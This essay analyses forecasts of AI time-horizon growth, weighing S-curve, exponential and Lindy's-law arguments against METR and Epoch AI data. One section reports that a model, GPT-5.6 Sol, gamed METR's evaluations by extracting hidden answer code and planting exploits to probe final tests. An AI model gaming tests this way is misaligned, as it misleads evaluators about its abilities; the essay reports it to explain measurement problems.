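The paper doesn't give the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it roughly because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. If the curve was near that level in June 2025, its ceiling was about 220 minutes. On this curve, no future model would ever reach a time horizon of four hours.

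According to Ge and colleagues, METR had tried an S-curve too and placed the inflection point far in the future. The current version of METR's paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gives no such date. It compares an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and finds that only the exponential fits well, with an R² of at least 0.96. (R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.)

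Kwa and colleagues decided against fitting curves with more parameters because they had only 12 frontier models. They wrote that, without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The high R² of their exponential fit is good evidence against linear growth, but not against an S-curve with a distant ceiling, because that would fit the same points just as well. METR's data supported exponential growth up to 2025 but didn't show how long it would last.

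### What the error scores measure

Ge and colleagues compared curves by their mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between each model's horizon and the curve. The error was 27.37 for their S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as they appear to be, the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes.

Much of the S-curve's apparently decisive advantage comes from how the researchers fitted the curves. METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a miss by a factor of two as equally bad for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues chose their S-curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, then scored both curves by the same measure.

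The choice of error measure matters because the horizons range from seconds to hours. If errors are measured in minutes and squared, a curve that put GPT-2's two-second horizon at 20 seconds would be wrong by a factor of ten but would add only 0.09 to the total, because the miss is 0.3 minutes. A curve that is 10% off for a model with a 160-minute horizon misses by 16 minutes and adds 256. Scored this way, a curve can be badly wrong about most of the history and still do well if it passes close to the last few models.

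The paper's other scores also show how much the fitting method matters. They come from a more complex model that splits AI ability into two parts, each of which can follow one of three types of curve.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Errors in the horizon | 27.37 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | Probability of the models' task results | 203.69 |
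| METR's exponential | Errors in the logarithm of the horizon | 339.93 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) | Probability of the models' task results | 511.80 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Probability of the models' task results | 2,874.67 |

The single S-curve is the only model that the researchers fitted directly to the quantity in the last column. Its error is less than a seventh of the error of the two-part model with S-curves, even though the two-part model is more flexible. The three two-part versions are more comparable with each other, and the S-curve version has the lowest error of the three, which gives the paper's argument some support.

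All these scores are also in-sample, meaning that they measure how well each curve matches the data used to fit it. This favors the S-curve, which has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two and, with a high enough ceiling, can copy any exponential almost exactly. If both curves are fitted in the same way, the best S-curve can't do noticeably worse than the best exponential, even when the true trend is exponential. A fair test would compare both curves with results from models released after the fit.

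Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call the comparison "not fair" because the methods optimise different things, and they say they had too few models to use anything but in-sample scores. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they write that the data "does not support exponential growth" even over shorter periods. The paper's evidence supports the weaker claim that an S-curve was also compatible with the data.

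### Base ability times reasoning ability

The two-part model has a more interesting argument behind it than the single S-curve. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

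The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and the reasoning part is zero for models without this training. In the main version, base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were already running out of room to improve when reasoning was added, which kept total growth going.

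They also prove a theorem about the product of several S-curves. Suppose k technologies start out growing at the same rate and reach their inflection points at regular intervals. Before the first inflection point, the growth rates add up, so the product grows k times as fast as any one technology. Each technology stops contributing to growth soon after it passes its inflection point. With three technologies, the total growth rate falls from 3 units to 2, then 1, then roughly 0. After the last inflection point, the product is always at least a quarter of its maximum.

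Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth will end unless new breakthroughs keep arriving. They interpret METR's straight line as an implicit prediction that breakthroughs will continue. The airspeed record followed this pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten, three or four generations of engines each improved, reached their limits and gave way to a better technology. The record then stopped at around 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

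The theorem doesn't show that AI is near the end of such a sequence, because it assumes a fixed number of technologies, all growing from the start. Under that assumption, total growth can only slow down. In METR's data, growth held steady or sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fitted model can reproduce this because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and a lot later, but the theorem leaves it out. A third technology could have the same effect, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely that is.

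The inflection date for reasoning is also doubtful. The last model in the data came out in November 2025, more than six months before the supposed inflection point, so the estimate uses only data from before the turn. The simulations and the Spanish epidemic suggest that such an estimate could easily be wrong by years.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 refuted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the Wharton paper. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. A 40% cut, like the one METR saw for one model after excluding public tasks, would still leave Opus 4.6 at about seven hours, nearly twice the ceiling.

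In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the paper first in a list of premature S-curve forecasts. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but says "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". His criticism is a little unfair because it treats the curve as a straightforward prediction. Ge and colleagues say they aim only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

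Despite the disclaimer, they made a strong claim about the future, even if nobody calls it a forecast. They said that the inflection point had already passed, and on a logistic curve that means the horizon can never reach twice its level at that point. *Position*, a later version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps both the disclaimer and the claim about the inflection point, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The title changed from a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially to a statement that they are not.

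One model's 12-hour result is weaker evidence against the S-curve than it might seem, because the exponential also predicted much less than 12 hours. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, METR's original seven-month doubling time gives about five hours by February 2026. The 12-hour result favours the exponential over a plateau at 220 minutes by only about 2 to 1 if the noise is a factor of 2, but by about 100 to 1 if it is a factor of 1.3.

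Later models exceeded the curve's supposed ceiling by growing margins. By April 2026 the best horizon was about 17 hours, and by November, according to Faisal's report, models were finishing tasks that take people about a work week. The curve could still be right only if a series of measurement errors had all inflated the results, which is implausible.

The two-part model held up better at first. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 counted against both roughly equally. It projected a plateau after that, and its formula limits how high the plateau can be. In the model, reasoning was at half its ceiling in June 2026, so further gains from reasoning could at most double the horizon. Base ability was already past half its ceiling, so it could at most double the horizon again.

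Extending the seven-month trend from o3 gives a horizon of just under eight hours for early July 2026, and four times that is about 31 hours. The latest models have finished some week-long tasks, and a work week is 40 hours, so they seem to have passed this limit too. The calculation is rough, and finishing some tasks of that length does not mean a model has a 50% horizon of a week. Still, the forecast of a plateau from mid-2026 looks wrong so far.

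These failures rule out only the specific ceilings and dates those curves predicted. Growth could still follow an S-curve with a ceiling at a month or a year of human work, and the failures don't show how long growth will continue. METR's original exponential also underestimated growth. But if a forecaster responds to each new AI model by fitting another S-curve with a higher ceiling, those forecasts deserve little weight, because the same method has already put the ceiling too low.

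Evidence beyond the growth data can help predict where a curve will level off. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size settled down only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Because mosquito numbers drop from May each year, the researchers could place the turning point before then, which improved their estimates. A forecaster arguing for a particular ceiling on AI progress would need comparable knowledge of what will slow it down, such as how much more computing power companies can afford to buy.

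## Comparing curves by how well they predict new data

Ge and colleagues scored their curves only on the data used to fit them. Researchers can fit each curve to the earlier results and check how well it predicts the later ones, which is a fairer test and doesn't require waiting years for new models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way on four measures of AI ability.

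### How an expanding-window test works

Epoch AI repeated the test many times, with a little more data each time. For METR's time horizon, the steps were:

1. Fit all eight curves to the models released up to January 2024.
2. Extend each curve and measure how far it misses the results of models released over the next six months.
3. Add the next model to the data, refit the curves, and predict the following six months.
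4. Continue until the data run out, then average each curve's errors.

The error at each step is the root mean square error. Epoch AI also scored predictions for the next model alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months ahead, but it chose the six-month score as the main one beforehand, so it couldn't pick whichever score gave the most striking result.

To see how the scoring works, suppose someone measures the time horizon every six months and counts how many times it has doubled since the start. The readings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so growth becomes twice as fast after the fourth reading. The table shows what three curves predict for each of the last three readings, using only the readings before it. The bent line can change slope at the fourth reading, but it stays straight until there are later readings to fit.

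| Actual reading | Straight line | Bent line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 7.8 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Root mean square error | 1.14 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

All three curves miss the first fast reading, because the earlier data contain no sign of it. After that, the straight line keeps predicting too low, because the slow early readings hold its slope down. The bent line and the quadratic adapt and score almost the same on the test, though only the bent line has the right shape. But if we fit both to all seven readings and extend them by two years, the bent line reaches 17 doublings and the quadratic 20.8, a 14-fold difference in the time horizon.

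### Four measures and eight curves

Two of the measures are the ECI, which has data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

To combine tests of different difficulty, Epoch AI used a model that is common in educational testing. The chance that an AI model answers a question correctly is

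p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one point above it has a 73% chance. Finding the values that best match all the answers together puts every model on one scale.

Epoch AI then fitted these eight curves, where y is the score and t is time:

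| Curve | Formula | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The doubling time never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have one doubling time and other models another |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | The doubling time may change once, if the data justify a break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The doubling time shrinks slowly |
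| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The growth rate rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The curve names can be confusing because the time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale here. The straight line represents the steady exponential growth shown in the earlier charts, and the curve called exponential represents much faster growth.

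None of the eight curves approaches a ceiling. The reasoning split and the piecewise line could show a slowdown, since their later line can be flatter, but the other curves can only stay straight or get steeper. The test can show whether progress has accelerated, but not whether a plateau is coming. Adding an S-curve with a distant ceiling would probably have made little difference over only six months.

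### Three of the four measures accelerated

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split was the best predictor across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Companies began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the split doesn't show which change was responsible.

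Several other curves that grow faster than a straight line also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The reasoning split implies that the pace increased once, in 2024, and has been steady since, while the quadratic and the hyperbola imply that progress is still accelerating. The results are evidence against AI continuing to improve at its pre-2024 rate, but they don't show whether the faster rate is constant.

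Epoch AI compared the curves on four versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, one of them smoothed so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. To test how robust its rankings were, Epoch AI dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and checked whether a different curve ranked first. It kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns, and calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

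Even so, three measures out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds. The ECI test began in June 2024, fewer than four separate six-month periods before Epoch AI published in April 2026, so most of the rounds test the curves on the same stretch of history. The measures also overlap, because the third covers only mathematics, and Todd says the best guess is that progress in mathematics drives much of the ECI at its upper end. Epoch AI also chose its curves after reasoning models had arrived, and a forecaster in January 2024 would not have known to fit a separate line for them.

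WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have prepared models for the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real change of pace.

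The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

METR's earlier study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. Progress was slower for Tesla's self-driving system, whose time horizon was doubling only about once every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

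### How the starting date changes the answer

Forecasters who prefer a simple exponential still have to decide which AI models to fit it to. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170, and calculated the doubling time from three starting dates.

| First year included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
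|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

People can therefore cite the same table as evidence of less than fourfold growth a year or of seventeenfold growth. The first row is the same for both sets of tasks partly because METR reused old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

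The change of tasks accounts for some of the apparent acceleration. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising those for later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days with the new tasks and 129 to 211 with the old, so the two estimates are compatible.

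A shorter period gives more up-to-date information but bases the estimate on fewer models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Five months later, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks, shorter than both his 2024 and 2025 figures. He may have calculated his figures differently, but new models had also come out, and models at the end of a short record strongly affect the slope.

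Epoch AI's test is a better way to choose than picking a date by eye. Since separate lines predicted better than a single line from 2023, an average across both periods probably understates the current pace. That favours METR's estimate from 2024 onwards, although METR's table gives no margin of error for it.

### Why the newest estimates are so uncertain

The steepest estimates depend most on recent models, and those are the ones METR has had most trouble measuring. To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths:

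p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. A curve that shallow is hard to pin down at the long end.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the figure doubles every four months, the top of that range is more than a year of progress ahead of the bottom. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like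 8 or 20 hours.

The range is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and no task in the set was longer than about 30 hours. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people successfully completing five of these and estimated the lengths of the other 26. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

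Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. Lee calculates that one 160-hour attempt would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to do it.

Opus 4.6's estimate also depends on its failures on easy tasks, which surprisingly raise its 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

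A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had a similar effect. Its fitting method penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less, so the trend now rises slightly more slowly. The other reasonable changes METR tried mostly lowered recent 50% horizons too. Different curve shapes lowered them by up to 35%, and allowing for errors in task lengths might lower Opus 4.6's by another 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of that figure.

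These errors matter much more over a few months than over several years. The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which implies a doubling every two months. When METR excluded its public tasks, it got 7.2 hours for Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of nearly five months. But between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, using 7.2 hours instead of 12 only lengthens the average doubling time from about 4.6 months to 5.0. The long-term growth is well established, but a sudden acceleration between two consecutive models could easily be a measurement error.

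### Three values for one model

By June 2026, METR also had to decide what counted as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn what the final tests would check.

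| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 18 months of progress if the value doubles every four months. Each way of scoring cheating has a problem. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. But excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

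That judgement is sensible, but if METR relies on the trend to decide how capable a model is, that model can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

### What the data since April add

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is the newest check on these curves. METR also added more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates for the periods starting in 2023 and 2024.

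We can also use the update for a rough test of the January estimates. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. From that starting point, a doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of about 14 hours by early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. A doubling time of 131 days predicts 24 hours, and 89 days predicts 49. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the 89-day doubling time came closest.

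Assuming noise of a factor of 2, that result favours the 89-day rate over the 196-day rate by about 2.8 to 1, but over the 131-day rate by only 1.3 to 1. Even these ratios may overstate the evidence, because METR changed its tasks in between and Astra's 40 hours is based only on news reports of week-long tasks.

An earlier test of whether progress was accelerating again was also inconclusive. Todd used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. If the horizon had instead kept doubling every four months from the one hour he gives for Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 1.4 hours. METR's figure in May was 3.1 hours, roughly halfway between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale.

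The ECI has since partly supported a steady pace after the change in 2024. The rate reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* for OpenAI's version of the index since August 2025 is only 17% above Epoch AI's rate since late 2024. Differences between the two versions could explain some of that gap. Anthropic's results suggest a larger acceleration, about 1.9 times according to Zvi, but only when they include its unreleased models, which an analysis of public models would miss.

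## Choosing a default when the causes are unknown

Past results can show how fast AI has improved, but not how long that pace will last. Scott Alexander thinks the best way to predict that is to understand what causes the trend. In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he proposed Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust anyone's model of the causes. Under this rule, they would expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

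Alexander illustrates the rule with geysers. Suppose you know nothing about geysers and pass one that, according to its sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to be extraordinarily lucky to arrive in the last hour of such a long wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is likely. In both cases, the median forecast for the remaining wait is the time since the last eruption.

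### Where the 22% comes from

Let a be the age of a trend in years. Under Alexander's version of the rule, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is a/(a + s), so

P(ends within s years) = 1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s).

When s equals a, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age. The geyser that erupted ten minutes ago has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting in the next hour. For the other geyser, the chance is about 1 in 880 million.

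Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

He says we might expect the trend to last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly that very long survival times raise the average without limit. A seven-year trend, for example, would have a 1% chance of lasting another 693 years.

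Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the median and mean of a trend's remaining lifetime can't both equal its current age, a. If the mean does, the chance of lasting s more years is (a/(a + s))². A seven-year trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median of only 2.9 more years, rather than seven. Two people can therefore apply Lindy's law to the same trend and get quite different forecasts.

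### What counts as the same trend

The starting date matters just as much. The table uses Alexander's formula with three possible dates.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took over image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Spring 2024, when growth sped up | about 2.6 years | about 43% | about 66% |

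Alexander's own reasoning favours counting from the most recent change. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should be "the amount of time since the last change". Epoch AI's comparison of curves found that the pace changed in 2024, so by his rule the chance of another change within two years is 43%, nearly twice the figure he gives.

If the trend changes, progress could plateau, but it could also speed up again or return to the slower exponential growth it had before 2024.

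A forecaster can therefore accept both figures if the 22% is the chance that the older trend ends within two years and the 43% is the chance that the recent, faster trend does. Suppose for simplicity that both trends can end only by slowing down. Then there is a 22% chance that growth falls below even its older pace within two years, a 21% chance that it loses only its recent extra speed, and a 57% chance that the recent pace holds.

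Whether a trend has ended can also depend on the measure used. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but the total computing power of a chip kept growing because manufacturers put more processors on each one. Someone who had correctly forecast the end of faster clocks would have been wrong to conclude that computers were about to stop improving.

### Gott's argument and the old dogs

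The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named Lindy's law in 1982, after an anecdote about comedians' careers. Alexander's geyser argument is closer to one that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Gott assumed that we see a phenomenon at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it will last at least Y times as long as it already has is therefore 1/(1 + Y). For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance of at least two more years (Y = 2/7) is 7/9, which again leaves a 22% chance of it ending within two years.

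Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969 (Caves, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, 2000). The Wall was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. This is weak evidence for the rule, since the prediction had an even chance of success. Gott usually gives 95% ranges, which are so wide that they are hard to test. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the range is about nine weeks to 273 more years.

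Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a later paper with the same main title, objects that Gott's assumption doesn't help once we know the age. If you walk into a cinema at a random moment during a two-hour film, there is a 50% chance that the film is less than half over. But if you then learn that it started 100 minutes ago, you know that 20 minutes remain, whereas Gott's rule gives even odds of at least another 100. Your prediction should then depend on what you already believed about the lengths of films.

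Caves tried to get Gott to bet on the rule. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and picked the six that were over ten. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by mid-2008 all six dogs had died.

Caves concludes that the rule is correct if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², which means that no particular length of time stands out in advance. He would use it only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Dogs have an obvious one, and AI has some too, including how long companies take to build data centres and how many more years they can afford to keep increasing their spending. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these inputs think the current rate of scaling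 can continue for another few years, so he is deliberately leaving known information out of his calculation.

### When ignorance does produce Lindy's law

Ord derives the rule without assuming that we arrive at a random moment. Suppose a trend has a constant risk k of ending per year, but we don't know k and consider every value from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. The chance of surviving to age t at a known risk is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible risks gives

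S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt) once Kt is large.

The chance that a trend of age a lasts s more years is S(a + s)/S(a) = a/(a + s), the same formula as before. This chance rises with a because each year the trend survives is evidence that its risk of ending was low all along, not because the risk itself falls.

This derivation makes the assumptions easier to check. If we know that the risk is above some minimum, a trend's expected remaining life eventually stops growing with its age. If the risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, a seven-year-old trend's chance of ending within two years is 40% rather than 22%. If the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, Lindy's law fails altogether. This could apply to AI, because a trend that depends on exponentially growing spending uses up its remaining room for growth faster and faster.

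Nobody seems to have collected the lifetimes of many technological trends to see which of these patterns they follow. Alexander wonders in passing what his chosen distribution would even mean for AI. His 22% is best treated as a rough starting point, and 40% is equally defensible.

### Plateaus predicted too early, and trends that bent

Alexander supports his default with cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten and it didn't. Besides the Wharton curve, he gives two:

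- In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow. It kept going, although he says South Korea's rate may have levelled off last year.
- Forecasts of solar power repeatedly showed new installations levelling off, and installations kept growing. Alexander attributes these to the "World Energy Organization", but they come from the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency publishes.

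The solar case is slightly less damning than it looks, because the agency presents its projections as scenarios based on government policies, not predictions. Still, many readers used them as predictions, and they were too low year after year.

The larger problem is that Alexander chose only failures for his list, which he calls a "Hall Of Fame" for misidentified S-curves. The list shows that experts can call a plateau too early several times in a row, but not how often such calls are wrong. To measure that rate, someone would have to collect predictions of a plateau before knowing how they turned out.

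It is easy to list cases that point the other way. Alexander's post includes one, the airspeed record, which stopped rising in 1976 after about 70 years of progress. Under Lindy's law, the trend would have had less than a 3% chance at that point of ending within two years. This isn't a fair test either, because we chose to apply the rule at that moment knowing that the trend ended there.

World population is another trend that slowed. In the mid-1960s it was growing by about 2% a year, and at that rate it would now be about 11 billion. But the growth rate fell as families had fewer children. Population has since risen almost in a straight line, by about a billion every 12 years, and is now a little over 8 billion.

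Experts can also be too optimistic for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) mentions that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three over several decades. This is the opposite of the mistake in Alexander's solar example, which also comes from the energy industry.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond also provide more systematic evidence. They collected the yearly costs of products ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, then tested how well past trends would have predicted later costs. Their model is a random walk with drift:

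yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. In this model a shock is permanent. If costs fall unusually far one year, the forecast for every later year starts from the new, lower level, instead of expecting costs to return to the old line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended the average rate of the previous m years. The expected squared error is then proportional to

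τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the growth rate from limited data, since a small error in the rate causes a larger forecast error the further ahead one extends it. The table shows how the typical error, the square root of this expression, grows with the length of the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error using 5 years of change | Typical error using 16 years of change |
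|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

Each column shows errors relative to its own error one year ahead. A forecast based on only five years of change is about nine times as uncertain for 20 years ahead as for next year. But the expected improvement is 20 times as large, so the direction of a steady trend becomes safer to predict even as the exact level becomes harder. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated in 2015 that solar panels had about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

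They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only data available at the time. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than the simple model implies because good years tend to follow good years. At long range, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though there was no clear sign of this bias up to 11 years ahead and the data beyond that are thin. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the method useless.

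Forecasts also became more accurate as the researchers used more years of history, up to the maximum of 16 they tested. For these products, the long-run rate was a better guide than the most recent one. Epoch AI found the reverse for AI, so it would be risky to apply this finding there.

Farmer and Lafond's sample probably makes trends look more dependable than they are. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period. A forecaster during that period could not have known which ones to drop. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis made many chemicals more expensive to produce. They say their basic results don't depend on which series they include, but where the data stopped before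 the crisis, they couldn't test whether the trends continued through it.

Even so, their results suggest a different kind of default from Lindy's law. Faster-improving technologies were less predictable, and the typical yearly shock was roughly three-quarters as large as the average yearly improvement. Suppose the same were true of METR's time horizon, measured in doublings, and we had seven years of data. Their formula would then give roughly these chances for the next two years:

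- a 25% chance that growth is less than half its past rate, including about an 11% chance that the horizon doesn't grow at all
- a 50% chance that growth is between half and one and a half times its past rate
- a 25% chance that growth is faster than that.

This is a stretch, because a time horizon isn't a cost and has grown faster than anything in the sample. The fastest improvement in the sample was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. But this default is still more useful here than Alexander's, because it allows for acceleration as well as slowdown and doesn't require deciding when a trend has ended.

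### Who has to justify their forecast

Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either explain where existing models of the causes go wrong or justify rejecting Lindy's law.

This is a fair demand of someone who is sure that progress is about to stop. But whether Lindy's law favours the people who expect AI to reach the alarming level depends on how far away that level is. Suppose the time horizon is now one work week, or 40 hours, and doubles every four months. The table shows the chance, under Alexander's formula, that this pace lasts long enough to reach each of two levels.

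| Level | Time needed at the current pace | If the trend is 7 years old | If it is 2.6 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 1.9 years | 79% | 58% |
| A thousand work years | 5.2 years | 57% | 33% |

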